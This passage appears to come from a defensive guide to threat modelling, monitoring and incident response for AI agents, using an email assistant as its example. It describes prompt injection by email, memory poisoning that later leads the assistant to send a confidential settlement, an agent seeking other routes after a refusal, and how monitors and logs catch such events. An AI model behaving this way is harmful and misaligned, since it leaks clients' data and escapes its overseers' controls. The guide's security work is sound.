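An analyst can read the code of an ordinary process and work out which outputs a given input can produce. Nobody can do this for a language model, so the safe assumption is that any input may lead to any tool call. The most important boundary is therefore between the model's output and the code that acts on it. A boundary where mail enters is still useful, because the runtime can label the text there, but text from both sides of the boundary then mixes in the model's context.

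STRIDE also directs attention to opponents. If the assistant confuses two contacts with the same surname, the result is information disclosure, but a team that asks only how an attacker could cause a disclosure may never think of it. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from May 2026 that agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, recommends a method from safety engineering called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts take each action a system can order and ask how it could do harm in four ways. For the assistant's outgoing actions, the answers might be:

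- **The action doesn't happen when it should.** A reply never leaves, and a legal deadline passes.
- **The action happens when it shouldn't.** The settlement goes to the wrong person.
- **The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** An acceptance leaves before the lawyer has read the offer.
- **The action stops too soon or goes on too long.** A link to a shared file still works after the case has closed.

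None of these needs an attacker, so the method catches honest errors and overreach that a team using STRIDE alone could miss.

### What the agent-specific schemes add

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its list of common web vulnerabilities, published a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Its categories are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, compromised supply chains, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. A designer who knows only web security might well overlook the risks from an agent's memory or from employees who readily believe a confident summary.

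MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It groups techniques by *tactic*, the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. This suits investigators because a real attack usually has several steps. An attacker might get into the email assistant with an injected email, stay in through a poisoned memory and take data out with the send function.

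Chu's April 2026 threat model organises threats by location and time. Its seven layers are the foundation model, the agent's reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem of suppliers, and governance. Its four time classes depend on whether an attack takes effect within one model call, during a session, across sessions, or through something outside the normal sequence of sessions, such as a backdoor in the model's weights. The model is meant to help designers place controls. A label like "adversarial input" could refer to an attack on the model or a poisoned document in memory, and these need defences in different places.

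The time classes are the most useful addition. A team that tests the assistant in single sessions will miss an email that does damage three weeks later. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tested attacks across sessions, although Motwani's 60-session experiment has since done so for memory.

Chu also offers a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. But a control can still prevent harm from an attack it cannot detect, so the theorem does not imply that every layer needs its own complete defence. For example, a poisoned memory does no harm outside the company until it leads to an action, and a check on the send function can block the message without detecting the poison.

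### Are the categories distinct enough to use?

The categories are distinct enough for a checklist, but a single attack can fall into several of them. Suppose a stranger's email leaves a false note in the assistant's memory, and a week later the note leads the assistant to send out the settlement. Under OWASP's list, this is memory poisoning, goal hijacking, tool misuse and probably abuse of privilege. Under STRIDE, it is tampering, elevation of privilege and information disclosure. In Chu's model, the attack enters through a tool, persists in memory and ends with another tool call.

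Chu's data offer only limited evidence that the layers separate threats well. The survey made 144 placements of 116 papers in its grid, so at least 88 papers (76%) went in only one cell. But one person did all the sorting, and a rule sent ambiguous papers to the lower layer and the faster time class. The survey did not check whether a second person would have made the same choices.

A company could run that check on a scheme before adopting it. Two people label the same incidents separately, and the company calculates

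κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 70% of incidents and would agree on 30% by chance, κ is 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.57, the company should be wary of reports that one category of incident has risen by a few percent.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes each threat by the parts of the system it affects, the trust boundaries it crosses, the security properties it violates and the agent designs in which researchers have tested it. A threat can have as many labels as necessary under each heading. This describes the memory attack better than a single category does, but it doesn't record the order of events, so an investigator would still need a timeline.

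For design work, grouping threats by the controls they need is more useful than grouping them by category. Goal hijacking and tool misuse can share a check on outgoing mail. Memory poisoning also needs origin labels and a way to delete what the assistant learned, so it should be listed separately.

### Extend the old frameworks or write new ones?

Most official and industry bodies want to extend existing frameworks. When NIST asked for advice on securing agents, it received more than 80 substantive comments. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), NIST's report AI 800-5, found wide agreement that agents present new threats and that established principles remain relevant but need adapting. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) identifies extending existing frameworks as the most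 common position in the comments, with Amazon and Microsoft among its supporters.

The case for extension is partly practical. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that AI systems face many of the same threats as other systems because they run on ordinary hardware, software and networks. If a separate discipline handled AI security, each team could assume the other was covering those threats. AWS likewise sees no need for a new security paradigm. Two of its four principles apply established secure development practices and traditional controls. The other two address what it considers new. They call for starting with fixed controls outside the model and giving an agent more autonomy only as evaluations justify it.

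That last principle depends on good evidence. AWS suggests recording what the agent recommended, what the human decided and what then happened. If reviewers approve almost everything, as most did in the Claude Code experiment, a long record of approvals is weak evidence about the agent. A company could include some proposals it knows to be bad and measure how many the reviewers reject.

By contrast, Mallah (2026) argues in *NIST RFI Response*, a filing for the Future of Life Institute, that threats to agents differ in kind from threats to traditional software and that prompt injection has no conventional analogue. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, takes a position between the two. Its June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, says existing frameworks were not designed for some of these problems but remain relevant to infrastructure.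 The Forum considers conventional controls well suited to tools and the environment in which an agent runs, but less suited to the model and its harness.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an existing defence may still work against a new kind of threat. Prompt injection is unlike SQL injection, yet least privilege limits the damage from both. The argument for new texts is strongest where an existing definition doesn't fit. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, both Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that current definitions of a security incident don't suit an authorised agent that causes harm. The US definition covers events that endanger information "without lawful authority" or violate a law or policy. If an assistant with valid permissions deletes important mail, and no policy forbids it, the definition may not cover the event.

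In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. (Under a September 2026 executive order, US agencies now write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence".) The document defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. It links its ten voluntary practices to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. It mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

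The new definition depends on what caused the action. An action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it, so the injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. This helps with statistics but is hard to apply during an emergency. When the settlement leaves the company, nobody may know yet whether a stranger's email or the assistant's own misjudgement was responsible, so the first response should be the same in either case.

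Extending existing security controls to AI systems also takes time. In 2025, NIST proposed five *control overlays*, which adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI system. Two would cover single agents and groups of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, still listed both as proposed after an update on 20 October 2026. Besides the concept paper, the page offered only one overlay document, an annotated outline for predictive AI. Work on terminology has gone further. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

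Wallsten and Oh Lam also caution about waiting for a standard. Even a voluntary standard may become the test of reasonable care in negligence cases, and NIST could give a vendor a lasting advantage by favouring its design.

### A threat model for the email assistant

Suppose the assistant can read the employee's mail, search the company's files, store memories and draft replies. It can send a reply only after the employee approves it. The scope of the threat model might be:

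- **What the company protects:** its confidential files and mail, and the employee's name as a sender.
- **From whom:** anyone who can send email, a thief who controls a colleague's account, and the assistant's own errors and overreach. Somebody who already controls the company's servers is out of scope.
- **What an attacker can do:** write any text, send many messages and test wordings beforehand on the same model.
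- **What the company trusts:** the runtime, the send function, the approval records, the confirmed contact list and the log. It doesn't trust the model.

The main table then covers the three matters that ordinary software settles in code.

| Matter | Failure | Who can cause it | Rule enforced in code | Left to the model's judgement | Test | Response when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of information | "Never send without approval" stops having any effect | A stranger whose email claims to cancel the rule, or nobody, if a summary omits it | The send function refuses any message without a recorded approval. The runtime copies the rule into each new context | Conflicts over tone, length and the order of work | Make the same forbidden request before and after ten summaries, by every sending route. No message may leave | End the session, restore the rule's original wording,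 and check everything sent since the rule disappeared |
| Trust in inputs | The assistant accepts a false claim, such as a new address for the company's lawyer | Anyone who can write to the mailbox, including an honest sender who is mistaken | Recipients must be on the confirmed contact list. Text keeps its origin label when it enters memory | Which messages matter, and which claims to point out as doubtful | Use pairs of emails with the same wording, one true and one false. Count false claims acted on and true claims blocked | Suspend the contact, warn affected people, and remove the email and every memory based on it |
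| Decision to act | The assistant tries to send the settlement to someone who should not have it, or looks for another route after a refusal | An attacker, a mistaken or overreaching model, or an employee who approves without reading | Only the approved text, attachments and recipient may leave. Network rules block other routes, and a cap limits messages per hour | Whether to propose a reply, and what it should say | Run adaptive attacks and tasks that are impossible within the rules. Count attempts and completed sends separately | Revoke access, save the records, contact the recipients and replay the run |

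The rules in code should pass every test, since one unapproved message shows that the send function has a fault or that messages can bypass it. Tests of the model's judgement can only measure how often it fails. The company needs to decide what failure rate it can tolerate and name someone who accepts the remaining risk. That risk includes the assistant putting a confidential detail in a draft to a legitimate recipient and the employee missing it.

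The Frontier Model Forum suggests much the same restrictions for an email agent as Meta's Rule of Two does. This threat model restricts recipients rather than senders because people outside the company write much of the company's legal mail.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out an assistant that handles confidential legal mail. A company that followed the advice could start with meeting requests and extend the assistant's access once it had evidence of how the assistant handled them.

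### What to log and watch

Besides the decision records described earlier, the company should log new permissions and credentials, every write to the agent's memory with its source, the documents each search returned, and every action the code refused. The joint guidance also recommends that a person review each request to delete logs before the system carries it out.

Such logs grow quickly because each context repeats the one before it. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, saving the whole context at each of 50 steps takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 2.6 million tokens. Saving only the additions takes 100,000 tokens, and software can rebuild any context from them. When compaction replaces text with a summary, the log needs a full copy of the new context.

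A monitor that flags unusual behaviour will produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and one is harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 100 false alarms a day and, on average, 0.9 real ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real, and staff may soon stop reading them.

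It makes sense to start with events that have a clear meaning, such as an attempt to send without approval, a message to a new recipient or an attempt to edit the log. Less certain signals can go into a queue for later review, or trigger an alarm only in combination. The joint guidance recommends watching for mismatches between an agent's stated plan and its actions. How to monitor agents without compromising users' privacy is still an open problem, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

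### Replaying a run that may not repeat

Investigators need to be able to replay a run in two ways. In *playback*, the runtime receives the recorded model outputs and tool results in their original order instead of calling the model, so investigators see exactly what happened. They can also add a new rule to the send function and see whether it would have blocked the message.

*Resampling* shows how likely the event was. Investigators restore the exact context from just before the harmful step and run the model many times, with simulated tools so that nothing leaves the company. If the assistant tries to send the settlement in 12 of 100 runs, the true rate is probably between 7% and 20%. They then remove the stranger's email and repeat the runs. If the attempts disappear, the email very likely contributed. If they continue at the same rate, the cause is something else, perhaps a memory or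 the wording of the employee's request.

A resampled run becomes less faithful to the original as it goes on. Once the model asks for a file it did not open in the original run, the log has no result to return, and investigators have to supply one. They should therefore restart from several points near the harmful action as well as from the beginning.

They can resample only if they have the same model version, settings, tool descriptions, memory contents and context. A supplier may withdraw the model or change it without notice, so the company should ask in advance how long each version will remain available. Baek and colleagues found that incomplete records of these details also limit reproducibility in research on attacks. Playback still works without the model if the log is complete.

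### Revoking access and cleaning memory

Stopping the assistant's program is not enough, because its credentials may still work elsewhere. The company should:

1. Block new tool calls at the runtime.
2. Cancel the assistant's credentials at the mail server and file store, and those of any sub-agents.
3. Clear stored permission decisions, since a service that checked the assistant's rights only at startup may go on accepting its requests.
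4. Look for anything that would outlast the assistant, such as mail-forwarding rules, shared links, scheduled tasks and copied passwords.

These steps are much easier if the assistant has its own identity, because cancelling a shared login would lock the employee out as well.

Some services accept a credential until it expires, without checking whether anyone has revoked it. If a credential lasts an hour and the mail server allows ten messages a minute, the assistant could send up to 600 more messages after the company revokes it. With a five-minute credential, the limit is 50. The joint guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete.

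To clean the memory, the team first saves a copy as evidence and closes every open session, because the false text may still be in a context or a summary. The first of two options is then to remove the malicious email and everything derived from it, as Motwani's system does. This keeps unrelated memories, but it misses any entry with an incomplete record. It may also remove too much, since the email could have affected everything the assistant wrote while the email was in its context.

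The other option is to restore a copy of the memory from before the email arrived. That is more thorough, but if the company discovers the attack three weeks later, it also loses three weeks of legitimate memories. A sensible compromise is to restore the old copy and add back only entries that someone has confirmed from another source. The team should also check search indexes, other agents that received the text, and any training data drawn from the logs.

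Before restarting the assistant, the team should repeat the original attack and several variations, including in a later session. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. The team should contact the people affected without waiting for this work to finish. If the draft settlement has reached the other side, restoring the assistant's memory will not undo the disclosure, and the company's lawyers need to know before they next negotiate.
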